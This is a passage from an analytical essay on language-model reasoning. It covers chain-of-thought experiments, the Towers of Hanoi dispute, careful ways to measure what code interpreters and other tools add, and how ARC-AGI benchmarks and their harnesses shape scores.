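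A second group of results concerns whether the meaning of the reasoning text matters. In 2025 Kambhampati's group trained small transformers to find routes through mazes, using written-out search steps as the chain of thought. When the steps were swapped for those from unrelated mazes, the models still learned to solve the problems about as well. The extra text apparently helped for reasons that had little to do with its meaning. However, *Composition Collapse* reports a gap of 47 percentage points between a model trained by reinforcement learning and one that had learned to imitate its written reasoning, although the two knew the same facts. Copying the style of good reasoning was not enough. The small models in Koplow and colleagues' experiment also imitated the process of revising their answers after they lost the interpreter, and gained nothing by it.

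These findings are easier to reconcile if we consider how much the model needs the text to solve a given problem. A model can take in a hint in a single pass, so it can leave the hint out of what it writes afterwards. But it usually can't solve a problem with hundreds of dependent steps in one pass, so it has to keep its intermediate results in the text. When Corrêa and colleagues scrambled the names, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote far more, sometimes up to its limit of 65,536 tokens, as one would expect if it needed the text to solve the problem. So on hard problems the model probably does much of its reasoning in the chain of thought, even though the chain of thought may not be a complete or accurate account of that reasoning.

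### Inner speech

People also reason partly by talking to themselves, and the philosopher Cameron Buckner thinks this is the best way to understand what language models can contribute. His paper *The Talking of the Bot with Itself* begins with a disagreement about why young children often talk aloud when nobody is listening. Jean Piaget thought this was immature conversation that children grow out of. Lev Vygotsky thought it helped them solve problems and gradually turned into the silent inner speech of adults. A child learning to tie shoelaces, for instance, may recite a rhyme about rabbit ears to remember the next step and stay focused. Adults still seem to depend on inner speech for some tasks. For example, they find it harder to orient themselves by combining landmarks with the shape of a room while repeating a sentence.

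Buckner connects this with a part of Smolensky's theory that nobody could build in 1988. Smolensky thought that people have a slow process, in addition to their fast intuitions, that reads and follows rules expressed in language. These rules are valuable because many people can share them, check each other's use of them, and apply them with little experience. Buckner suggests that a language model could play this role in a larger system. It produces one word at a time, which makes it slow and sequential compared with perception, and its words can direct other components.

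In outline, Google's Inner Monologue robot used a vision system to describe the scene in words, a language model to propose the next action, and another component to report whether the action had succeeded. When researchers made a block too heavy to lift and told the system why the lift had failed, the model proposed finding a lighter one. Another system, Tree of Thoughts, had GPT-4 suggest and assess partial solutions while an ordinary program kept track of the alternatives. It solved 74% of its Game of 24 problems, while GPT-4 alone solved 7.3%. GPT-4's criticism of its own finished answers did very little good on the same game, so how a system organises the checking seems to matter a lot.

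In *Language and Thought* (2024), the philosopher Daniel Rothschild argues that words are so useful for this because language leaves out nearly everything except what we care about, which makes it much easier to predict what comes next. He notes that the whole of *War and Peace* takes up about as much storage as half a minute of poor-quality video. He added in 2026 that the success of reasoning models supports his argument.

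Buckner acknowledges that the comparison has limits. He considers language one component of intelligence, and a model trained only on text lacks most of the others, including a continuous memory of its own past, stable perception, a visual imagination, lasting goals, and what psychologists call executive functions, which keep a plan with many steps on course. A person who loses track of their inner speech still knows what they wanted and can see what is in front of them. A reasoning model has only its text, so its inner speech has to substitute for all these other faculties. Buckner was mainly describing models like GPT-3, and reinforcement learning has since made models much better at following long plans.

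### The difference that remains

The best models no longer differ very clearly from people in systematic composition. The models still make more mistakes when a problem gets deeper or its names are replaced with meaningless ones, but so do people, and the models can write down a general rule for an interpreter to apply. Fodor and Pylyshyn could still say that nobody has explained why a trained network should be systematic. That is a good reason to test a network widely, but it doesn't mean the network is unintelligent.

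The objection that models can't reliably check their own work is also weaker than it was in 2024. Current models can often find their own errors by going through a problem's explicit rules. For problems without such rules, nobody has a perfect way to check answers, and people often approve of their own bad ideas.

Control still marks a difference, because most of the evidence comes from well-defined problems that leave little to control. Blocksworld specifies the goal, the legal moves and what counts as success. Koplow and colleagues count OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result of September 2026 among the signs that reasoning models have some capacity to solve problems unlike those in their training. But mathematicians had stated that problem precisely years before, and a computer could check the proof. People regularly have to decide without such help what the problem is, whether it is worth solving,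 and when an answer is good enough. Since the regress argument fails, nothing in principle stops a model from learning to do this from examples, but success on well-defined problems doesn't show that it has.

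## How to measure what the tools contribute

A model with tools may score highly because it uses good judgement about how to use them, or because the problems need little judgement. To find out, researchers run the same model on the same problems with and without the tool. But they often change something else at the same time, such as the model's training or the amount of text it may write, and then credit the tool with the whole difference.

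### The same model with and without the tool

This kind of comparison is almost as old as chain-of-thought prompting. In 2023 Wenhu Chen and colleagues described "program of thoughts" prompting, in which a language model writes a Python program for a numerical problem and an interpreter runs it to get the answer. They wanted to separate computation from reasoning, and comparing scores with and without the interpreter is an obvious way to try.

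The difference between a model's scores with and without a tool shows only what that tool adds to that model. Suppose a model solves none of 100 problems alone and all of them with an interpreter. Neither deserves the credit for all 100, because the interpreter would also solve none without somebody to write the programs. To see what the model adds, one can keep the interpreter and change the model. If a weaker model solves 20 of the problems with the same interpreter, the other 80 depend on something the stronger model does better.

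A fair comparison trains two copies of a model on the same problems for the same time, one with a tool such as an interpreter and one without. If only the copy with the interpreter gets extra training, it may do better just because it has had more practice at mathematics. Taking the interpreter away from a model that has learned to rely on it is also unfair, because that model may do worse than one trained to work without it.

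They also need an equal budget, since a model that may write a million tokens will often beat the same model limited to ten thousand. An equal token limit leaves out the interpreter's computation. That is reasonable when testing what a model can do with a limited number of tokens, but a comparison of total computation should include the interpreter's share.

It also helps to sort the problems by how much of each one code can solve. An interpreter will obviously help to add up a million numbers. A gain on problems that need a proof or a clever idea would be more interesting, and an average over both kinds can hide it.

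Average scores also don't show which results changed. If a model's score rises from 50% to 60% when it gets a tool, it may have newly solved 10% of the problems and newly failed none, or newly solved 30% and newly failed 20%. In the second case, a system that used the tool only when it helped would score 80%.

### The Towers of Hanoi dispute

Much of the argument about tools and reasoning has centred on the Towers of Hanoi, a children's puzzle. A stack of discs sits on the first of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five discs need 31, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023.

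*The Illusion of Thinking*, published in June 2025 by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, used this puzzle and three others to test reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 without tools. The models had up to 64,000 tokens for each answer, and a program checked every move. Claude solved the five-disc puzzle almost every time. The models began to fail at seven or eight discs, and with a few more they almost never succeeded. As the puzzles got too hard for them, they also wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Even putting the complete method in the prompt, so that the models only had to follow it, made no real difference.

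Many people took this as proof that reasoning models don't reason, and Marcus wrote about it in the *Guardian*. Others blamed the test, including Alex Lawsen, who objected that the longest solutions didn't fit within the models' output limits. He also reported that the same models could write a short program that produced the whole solution.

The first objection is right about the largest puzzles, since twenty discs need more than a million moves, but it doesn't explain the failures at eight discs. In their revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with more than twelve discs and pointed out that the models typically made their first mistake at about move 40 of 255, long before they reached their output limit.

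Critics had a better case against another puzzle, River Crossing. Pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) notes that this is impossible for more than five pairs with a three-seat boat. Shojaee and colleagues at Apple had included such cases and counted them as failures. Given only solvable versions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably took 100 pairs across in a four-seat boat, but it struggled with five pairs and three seats, where very few sequences of crossings work. Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible cases and replied that the models they tested had mostly failed with only three pairs, which need 11 crossings.

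### Moving the discs one step at a time

If the models failed because the answer was too long, they should do better when they can give it in pieces. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini for a few moves at a time, with each request starting from the position it had reached. It still failed consistently with about eight discs or more. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse and began to struggle at four discs, often moving the same discs back and forth without breaking a rule. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) describes a similar test in which the model made each move with a tool call and then saw the new position. This didn't delay the collapse either, so keeping track of the discs for the model was not enough.

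Small error rates compound over a long solution, which may explain some of the failure and can make it look like a sudden inability to reason. At 99.9% accuracy per move, a model that never repairs a mistake would solve about 77% of eight-disc puzzles and 36% of ten-disc puzzles. With fifteen discs, which need 32,767 moves, it would succeed about six times in a thousand trillion.

This calculation fits one of Apple's results well. R1 solved 18.2% of eight-disc puzzles, which implies it got about 99.3% of moves right. At that accuracy it would solve only 3% of nine-disc puzzles, and its success rate did collapse at nine discs. But if errors were equally likely at every move, the first one should come at about the same point however many discs there are. Claude instead got past move 100 with ten discs but went wrong before move 50 with twelve.

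*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) found that mistakes cluster at particular positions. Pushkin and Abbé put the solution method in the prompt, allowed no outside tools and called the model separately for each move. In the Towers of Hanoi, OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% in any position, even with twelve discs. If the errors are independent, a vote among nine answers reduces an 8% error rate to about 0.03%. In 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues used one-move calls and voting to solve the puzzle with twenty discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves.

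Voting fails in Checker Jumping, another of Apple's puzzles, in which a row of red pieces and a row of blue pieces must swap places by sliding and jumping. Most moves were easy for the models, but in a few positions they were wrong more than half the time. If a model is wrong 60% of the time, a vote among nine answers is wrong about 73% of the time. Pushkin and Abbé had the model plan eight moves ahead whenever its answers disagreed, which let it detect when a move that looked good led to a dead end. With this method, o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles with 13 pieces of each colour, which need 195 moves.

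Given a suitable harness, models can carry out very long exact procedures without an interpreter. In these experiments, people supplied the method and decided how to divide the work, and the harness recorded the position. The results are good evidence that the models can make the individual moves, but little evidence about whether they could have organised the work themselves.

### The same puzzles with an interpreter

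In *Thinking Isn't an Illusion*, Song, Yue and Zhang (2025) gave Apple's puzzles to four models and let them use Python. In a useful extra condition, the model wrote a program-like solution and then had to work through it without an interpreter. The table compares DeepSeek's non-reasoning model, V3, with its reasoning model, R1. Each model had five attempts.

| Puzzle | Model | Answers directly | Writes code and works through it | Interpreter runs the code |
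|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanoi, 9 discs | V3 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Hanoi, 9 discs | R1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Blocks World, 3 blocks | V3 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Blocks World, 3 blocks | R1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Blocks World, 13 blocks | V3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Blocks World, 13 blocks | R1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Checker Jumping, 3 of each colour | V3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Checker Jumping, 3 of each colour | R1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the Towers of Hanoi with nine discs, writing code didn't help the models unless an interpreter ran it. Koplow and colleagues later found much the same with their hidden formulas. With the interpreter, all four models solved the puzzle every time at sizes up to thirteen discs, the largest tested.

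The interpreter also removed the effect of puzzle size. A correct program works for three blocks or thirteen, and a wrong one usually fails on both, so V3 solved one puzzle in five at every size of Blocks World. The score now measures how often a model writes the right program, rather than how long it can work without making a mistake. The reasoning models were clearly better at this, with five out of five against one or two for the others.

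V3 did worse on the smallest Blocks World puzzles with the interpreter than without it. It could solve puzzles with three blocks without the interpreter, but usually couldn't write a program to solve them. However, in the interpreter condition V3 was also asked to write code without a chain of thought first, so the two conditions differed in more than the tool.

The Checker Jumping result is odder, because three pieces of each colour allow only 140 possible arrangements, and a simple program could search them all in an instant. I would be surprised if R1 couldn't write one. The models couldn't see error messages and correct their code, which may partly explain the result, as may the required answer format. Song and colleagues also report that R1 solved River Crossing four times out of five with as many as thirteen pairs, using Apple's boat sizes. Thirteen pairs can't cross in a three-seat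 boat, so either the boat was bigger or the checking program accepted illegal crossings. There were only five attempts per puzzle, so I would trust little beyond the large differences in the table.

Shojaee and colleagues left tools out on purpose. They compare the puzzles to a mathematics exam in which students integrate by hand, because the teacher already knows the answers and wants to find out what the students understand. That is a fair reason to test a model without tools. Models that failed at nine discs still wrote a correct program every time, although Shojaee and colleagues ask how a model that can't reliably follow a series of steps could be expected to write complex code. People can also have one ability without the other, and many good programmers would lose their place while carrying out 511 moves.

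### Understanding or recall

The program for the Towers of Hanoi is only a few lines long. To move n discs, it moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disc to its destination, and then moves the n − 1 discs onto it. Someone who understands why this works for two discs can see that it works for any number. But the program is a standard exercise for beginners and will have appeared many times in a model's training data, so writing it correctly is weak evidence of understanding.

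A better test changes the rules slightly, so that the fourth-smallest disc may never rest on the middle peg. With five or more discs, the textbook program breaks this rule, because at some point it puts the four smallest discs there. The puzzle can still be solved, but each disc larger than the fourth has to go to the middle peg first and then to the third, with the smaller discs moving out of its way each time. Ten discs therefore take 11,663 moves instead of 1,023. A model that only remembers the usual program will probably produce it anyway, while one that understands the program can work out which part to change.

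The model should have an interpreter for both versions of the puzzle. Otherwise it might fail the new version just because the solution is longer. With the interpreter doing the moves, a large drop in the score is much more likely to mean that the model wrote the wrong program. Success would still need a closer look, because the model could write a general search through all 39,366 positions that the new rule allows for ten discs, which would be a sensible method but wouldn't require much insight into the puzzle.

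*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) reports that nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, were given altered riddles and responded to how the riddles looked rather than what they required. But the models answered without extended reasoning, so the result mainly concerns quick pattern completion.

Testers also need more than one altered version of each question. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) groups simple questions into families of four close variants. The best five models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right, but the average fell to 85.8% when a model had to answer every variant correctly on repeated attempts. Most of the wrong answers came from questions about images, so the result is stronger evidence of unreliable vision than of memorised reasoning, but testing only one variant would have missed the problem in either case.

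### Lin and Xu's test on competition mathematics

Puzzles are easy for a model with an interpreter when a well-known program solves them. Lin and Xu, whose proofs about tools came up earlier, also tested a model on competition mathematics, where it usually has to find the method first. They used reinforcement learning on 10,000 problems to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to use Python. Their main test was the 512 hardest problems that a program could reliably grade, drawn from a large collection.

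They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct.

| Attempts per problem | With Python | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.3% | 35.9% |
| 8 | 68.7% | 51.5% |
| 256 | 82.0% | 68.4% |

With Python, the model solved about as many problems in one attempt as it did in eight without it, and about as many in eight attempts as it did in 256 without it. Pass@256 is a generous measure because it counts a problem as solved if even one of 256 attempts is right, even if the model had no way of telling which one. It is useful here because a problem that a model fails 256 times is probably beyond its ability, rather than one it missed through bad luck.

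Lin and Xu also compared the results problem by problem. With Python, the model solved 79 problems (15.4%) that it had never solved in text, and failed nine (1.8%) that it had solved in text.

Both percentages are shares of all 512 problems. Some changes happen by chance, since a model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts has about a 40% chance of solving it in any set of 256 attempts. But if the tool made no difference, about as many problems should change in one direction as in the other, and a split of 79 to nine is far too uneven to be chance.

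Lin and Xu had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how well each problem suited code, from 1 (computation can't solve it) to 5 (a textbook algorithm solves it directly). The gain from Python was largest on the problems best suited to code, but even on those least suited to it, the model with Python was about 9 percentage points ahead at 256 attempts. Lin and Xu conclude that the model uses the interpreter for more than calculation. In one example, the model uses it to test special cases of an algebra problem, arrives at √3 as the likely answer, and then looks for a proof.

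This is plausible, but the two models compared may not have had the same training. Lin and Xu trained a text-only copy of the model in the same way as the copy with Python, and they plot the progress of both. But in the pass@k results, they call the text-only model "Qwen3 8B" and label only the model with Python as trained by reinforcement learning. If they used the original model there, some of the gain came from the extra training rather than from Python.

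The difference in training matters most for single-attempt scores, which this kind of training usually improves. It may matter less at 256 attempts. Lin and Xu cite earlier work in which text-only training raised the score for one attempt but did not extend the range of problems a model could eventually solve. If that holds here, the original model is a reasonable stand-in for one trained on text only. The 9-point gain on the least code-friendly problems most needs checking, because practice could explain it as easily as Python could. Both models also had to stop after 16,384 tokens, which probably hurt the text-only model more, since it had to write out its calculations.

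### Humanity's Last Exam

Most published comparisons for leading models are less careful than Lin and Xu's. A common one uses Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions across academic subjects. According to a summary page titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in 2026, scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them. The difference is 7.9 points, or about 200 questions.

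The tools included web search and code execution, so the two scores don't show which one helped. The version with tools could also use up to three million tokens, because the harness condensed its context every 50,000 tokens. If the version without tools had fewer tokens available, some of the 7.9 points came from that difference. Token budget alone can have a larger effect than that. The technology site All Things How reports that Claude Opus 4.7 scored 43.0% on the exam at its lowest effort setting, 55.4% at its second highest and 54.7% at its highest.

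The choice of questions also affects the result. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* says that the exam's makers looked for questions that a model got right with a search engine and wrong without one, and removed those that were easy to find on the web. This is reasonable for a test of expertise, but it means search will help less on this exam than on ordinary questions. Anthropic's testers blocked websites known to discuss the exam and used another model to look for answers copied from them. Without these precautions, a search engine might seem to improve a model's reasoning when it had only found the answers.

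Developers increasingly publish only the score with tools. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 57.2% for Astra and 65.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, both with tools. Mythos Preview scored almost the same as Astra, 56.8%, but without tools, so the similarity means very little.

### Using tools badly

A tool can raise a model's average score even if the model often uses it badly. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) examines six models that can call image tools while answering questions about pictures. The researchers intervened at several points in the process to see whether the evidence a tool returned affected the answer. Often it had no effect. In other cases the model used the evidence but had planned its calls poorly. Most of the improvement in accuracy came from the minority of cases in which the models used the tools sensibly.

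The number of calls is a poor measure of what a tool contributes. Lin and Xu changed their training method to encourage the model to use Python earlier. On one set of competition problems, it then made 3.3 calls per problem instead of 1.3, the first after about 1,000 tokens instead of 4,000, but its accuracy stayed about the same. They found no sign that it was writing pointless code to earn the reward, so the extra calls were probably reasonable attempts that didn't help.

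Another of their examples shows a model relying too much on its tool. The problem asks how many pairs of whole numbers up to 100 allow a certain polygon to exist. The model turned this into an equation for each pair and wrote a program that looked for a change of sign in each half of the range. A change of sign proves that the equation has a solution, but if there are two solutions in the same half, the sign changes twice and the program may detect neither change. The interpreter returned 940, and the model gave that as its answer without checking for this possibility. The answer is right because this never happens for these numbers, but the model hadn't shown that.

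A test that grades only final answers can't distinguish a model that checks its tools' results from one that accepts them unchecked. A tester could make a tool return a wrong result in some runs and count how often the model accepts it. The wrong results should include some that a quick check would expose, such as an even number as the answer to a question about large primes, because it would be unfair to expect a model to catch an error it has no way to detect.

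Models may also reason less when they have a tool. In *From Proof to Program* (2025), Farima Fatahi Bayat and colleagues gave models 1,679 competition problems for which Python is helpful but not sufficient. The interpreter raised the accuracy of final answers by up to 19.3 percentage points, but the written solutions got worse. Models tended to substitute the program's output for an argument, for example by checking a pattern in many cases and then assuming it always held. Their reasoning became less coherent as they called the interpreter more often.

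Less reasoning isn't always a fault. Qwen 3's reasoning version wrote less on some of Song and colleagues' puzzles when it had tools, and a model doesn't need to reason through 8,191 moves if a short program can generate them. Less reasoning is a fault when the model leaves out something the tool can't supply, such as a reason to believe that the program answers the question. In mathematics, testers should therefore grade the argument as well as the answer.

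Sometimes a tool helps less than its designers hoped because it fixes the wrong problem. *Clueing up LLMs with Tool-Augmented Deductive Reasoning* (2026) describes a detective game in which players identify a culprit from clues that build up over many turns. GPT-4o-mini had a table of the remaining possibilities to keep track of the clues, but it made wrong deductions about as often as it did without the table.

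In the same experiment, when only some of the players had the table, the whole group's accusations became almost as accurate as when everyone had it. Players without the table evidently benefited from those with it. Comparing the two kinds of player within one game would therefore suggest that the table made little difference, so agents that interact need to be tested with and without the tool in separate games.

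## How to test an agent on unfamiliar problems

Comparing a model's scores with and without tools shows what the tools add, but not whether the model could solve a problem unlike those in its training. For example, it may solve the Towers of Hanoi with a program it remembers from training. Testing how a model handles unfamiliar problems requires ones that nobody could have prepared it for, and these are hard to make. The computer scientist François Chollet, who co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, has been making such problems since 2019.

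### Why bought skill doesn't count

In his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet argues that developers can make a system skilled at almost any task by programming in their own solution or by training it on so much data that it rarely meets an unfamiliar case. Such a system may play superb chess and still fail at a slightly different game. Chollet therefore measures intelligence by how efficiently a system gains skill at new tasks, given its prior knowledge and amount of practice. The foundation's definition of AGI is based on this idea.

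This definition doesn't rule out tools, but it matters who made them. If an agent in a maze calls a ready-made maze solver, the skill belongs to whoever wrote the solver. But if the agent has only a code interpreter and writes the solver after looking at the maze, it has acquired the skill itself.

Chollet's own proposal for reaching AGI also combines pattern completion with exact programs. He wants a neural network to guide a search through possible programs until it finds one that fits the examples. An unguided search soon becomes impractical because the number of programs grows exponentially with their length. With 100 possible operations at each step, there are ten billion programs of five steps. If a network can narrow each choice to three plausible operations, only 243 programs are left, few enough for a computer to try them all. Kautz's language model sent its puzzles to an existing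 solver, whereas Chollet's system would have to write a new program for every problem.

### How the first two ARC tests fell

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1, the first test in the series, shows about three pairs of coloured grids. One hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to apply it to a new grid and get every cell right. The rules differ from puzzle to puzzle and use only ideas that most children have by age four, such as objects, simple shapes and counting.

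These puzzles are well suited to programs because anyone can test a candidate program on the example pairs and discard it if it gets one wrong. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the winners of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles by blindly searching through combinations of hand-made operations, and most entrants did something similar for the next three years.

Language models then improved the guesses. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (Moghe and Chin, 2026) describes a 2024 system by Jeremy Berman in which a model wrote Python programs, kept those that best fitted the examples and revised them. It scored 53.6% at about $29 per puzzle. A year later, Berman had a newer model write the rules as English instructions instead, and the score rose to 79.6% at $8.42 per puzzle. The better model probably explains much of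 the improvement, but the result shows that the "program" need not be computer code.

Moghe and Chin tested DeepSeek V3.2, with its thinking mode off, on 400 public puzzles and changed only the harness. The model solved 15.5% in one shot and 30% with a structured chain of thought. They then had several copies of the model describe the pattern, while another copy turned the descriptions into Python and tested the program on the examples. This raised the score to 57.5%. When the system could also look for a different pattern after a program failed, it solved 67.25%.

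The interpreter was much more useful for recognising a correct rule than for helping the model find one. Letting the model repair a program after seeing its errors added less than one percentage point in the 57.5% system. Checking finished programs against the examples picked out nearly all of the available right answers, so when the system failed, it was usually because no copy of the model had produced the right rule. The puzzles have been public for years, so some may have been in DeepSeek's training data, but that applies equally to every version of the harness.

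ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has puzzles that take a person about five minutes, compared with 30 seconds for the first version. At the end of that year, ARC Prize (2025) reported that the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6%. Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 31% to 54% when a harness made it repeatedly check and improve its solutions, at nearly 40 times the cost. By the summer of 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored over 90% on both versions, according to Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. In the contest that ended in December 2026, Yi-Chia Chen's system scored 91.25% on private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The system ran offline and used open-source AI, according to the winning team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026). The previous year's winner scored 24%.

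Some of this skill may come from training on similar puzzles. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the puzzles used numbers in place of colours and the prompt never mentioned ARC, yet the model matched the numbers to the right colours in its reasoning. The foundation concluded that the model had seen a lot of ARC data, though it couldn't tell whether Google had intended this or how much it helped. A developer can also generate millions of similar puzzles, have a model solve them, and train it on the solutions that worked, so even private puzzles it has never seen would resemble its training data.

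Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) conclude more broadly in *ARC Prize 2025* that AI reasoning depends on knowledge of the subject and human reasoning doesn't. The claim about humans is exaggerated, since someone who knows no chemistry can't reason very far about a chemical reaction. But people can learn an unfamiliar board game in a few minutes, and the ARC Prize Foundation's next test measures that kind of learning.

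### What an agent sees in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small video games that the foundation designed from scratch. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move, or click on a cell. Nothing happens between moves, so quick reactions don't help. In one game, the player has to turn a bucket and dip it in paint to copy a pattern in the corner of the screen.

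The player has to discover what the keys do, what counts as winning, and how to win. In the standard prompt, an AI is told only that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and that it should reply with an action. The player also usually has to use moves to test a theory, whereas the earlier puzzles came with solved examples on which a program could test one freely.

The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and each game's first level is easy enough to serve as a tutorial. Later levels combine what the player has learned. To check that two games were different, the designers compared the length of one program that could solve both with the combined length of two separate solutions. If the single program was less than half as long, the games were probably too similar. The designers also rejected levels that random play would solve more than once in 10,000 tries, apart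 from some tutorials.

Twenty-five of the games are public. The foundation uses another 55 to test commercial models and keeps the last 55 for its contest. The private games are harder and deliberately unlike the public ones, to limit how much practice on the public set helps. Keeping the test games secret doesn't prevent a developer from training a model on thousands of invented games in the same style.

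### How the score works

If a typical successful human needs h moves to finish a level and the agent needs a, the agent's score for that level is

(h / a)²,

with a small, capped bonus for beating the human. An agent that takes twice as many moves as the human gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one fifteenth of the total and the last is worth five fifteenths. The final score is the average over all games.

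Squaring makes the scores hard to interpret, because an agent that has learned the whole game can score almost the same as one that hasn't. An agent that finishes every level but always takes 50% more moves than the human scores 44%. An agent that matches the human on the first three of five levels but never finishes the fourth scores 40%.

The test counts only moves, so an agent can think for an hour or run a thousand programs between two moves without losing a point. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) explains that restarting a level counts as a move. In official tests, the foundation stops an agent that has used five times the human number of moves on a level.

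To measure human performance, the foundation brought 486 members of the public to a test centre in San Francisco. It paid them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed it without help. For each level, the baseline is the median number of moves among the people who finished that level. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that the baseline at the March 2026 launch was stricter, set by the second-best of the ten players.

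So the foundation's statement that humans can solve every game means that for each game, some people did, not that a typical person could solve them all. OpenAI estimated from the foundation's records that the average tester scored 48%, although Alberto writes that humans reliably score above 90%. People who gave up on a level lower the average but have no effect on the baseline. An AI that scores 100% has therefore done much better than an average tester.

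### Forgetting between moves

The first models to try the games did very badly. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays by two models that had scored below half a percent. The models often noticed what a key did without working out what it was for. They kept mistaking the games for ones they knew, such as Tetris, Frogger or Breakout, and wasted moves following the wrong rules. Sometimes they passed a level by luck and learned the wrong lesson. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 moves while believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required it to push objects and match shapes, and it never recovered from its mistake.

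This looks like the failure that sceptics expect of a pattern completer, which finds the nearest familiar pattern and can't abandon it. But the harness was also making it hard for models to learn. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) investigates the low scores of GPT-5.6 Sol and reports that the harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work the game out again each time. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began deleting the oldest messages. One frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the model could see no more than about 42 frames at a time.

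OpenAI changed both by using its own harness, which kept the private reasoning and used compaction to replace older material with a shorter version when the conversation grew too long. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol wrote about a sixth as much. Sol also finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

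OpenAI tested its own model on the easier public games and didn't publish a separate score for each change. Even so, such a large improvement with the same model makes it risky to judge a model's reasoning ability from the earlier replays, because someone who lost their train of thought after every move would also tend to fall back on the nearest familiar game.

### GPT-6 Astra

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes the two harnesses now used to test models. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own system for preserving the model's reasoning and compacting long conversations. In September 2026, ARC Prize published the results below for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the 55 semi-private games. Each run cost about $26,000 to $50,000 with the Standard harness and about $17,000 to $23,000 with the Provider Adapter.

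| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best-known comparison, 62.7% against 99.9%, uses the best score from each column, so it mixes two levels of effort. At high effort, the score rose from 54.8% with the Standard harness to 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. Astra did far better at max effort than at low effort with the Standard harness, but effort made almost no difference with the Provider Adapter, partly because the scores had little room to rise. A model probably also needs to think harder when it has to reconstruct the game from its notes before every move than when it can continue from where it left off.

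The 96.7% in the bottom row doesn't show what a model can do in a single pass, because ARC Prize doesn't explain what the "none" setting switches off. A model without private reasoning could still work things out in its visible notes, which would also be a chain of thought. Oddly, the score with the Standard harness was twice as high on "none" as on "low". If "none" does rule out all reasoning, the 96.7% would be evidence for pattern completion, because the model would have relied on intuition alone.

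Astra needed about half as many moves per level as the human baseline, on average. The foundation found that the leading models tend either to misunderstand a game or to play it about as efficiently as a person. Before the launch, it had expected that AI would still need many more moves than people, even when it won.

Later models show the same pattern. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the Provider Adapter and 70.3% with the Standard harness, and that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the best Standard score, 81.2%.

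### Memory is not the same as a tool

People often attribute all of this to "scaffolding", but for the claim about tools, it matters a lot whether the scaffolding preserves the model's thoughts or does some of its work.

If a model's private reasoning is kept between moves, the model can read its earlier chain of thought, as it already can within a single long answer. This gives it no new ability to calculate. It also makes a comparison with people fairer, because human players can remember their plans from one move to the next.

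Self-written notes are also just text, but the model has to decide what will matter later. Like Turing's interrupted worker, it has only the last note to go on. The Standard score therefore measures how well a model writes notes as well as how well it plays. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should manage under these conditions, which are the same for every company's model. But a person with a poor memory for their own plans can still be good at working out a new game, so a low Standard score is weak evidence that a model can't work one out.

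A code sandbox is different because it lets the agent run programs that search thousands of possible moves, and none of that search counts towards the score. Programs can also save files, so a sandbox provides memory as well as calculation, and a gain from adding one could come from either.

Neither official harness includes a sandbox, so Astra seems to have scored 99.9% through repeated passes alone. But the foundation can't see the reasoning that OpenAI's system preserves, and *ARC-AGI-3* notes that a model might use its developer's tools behind the scenes.

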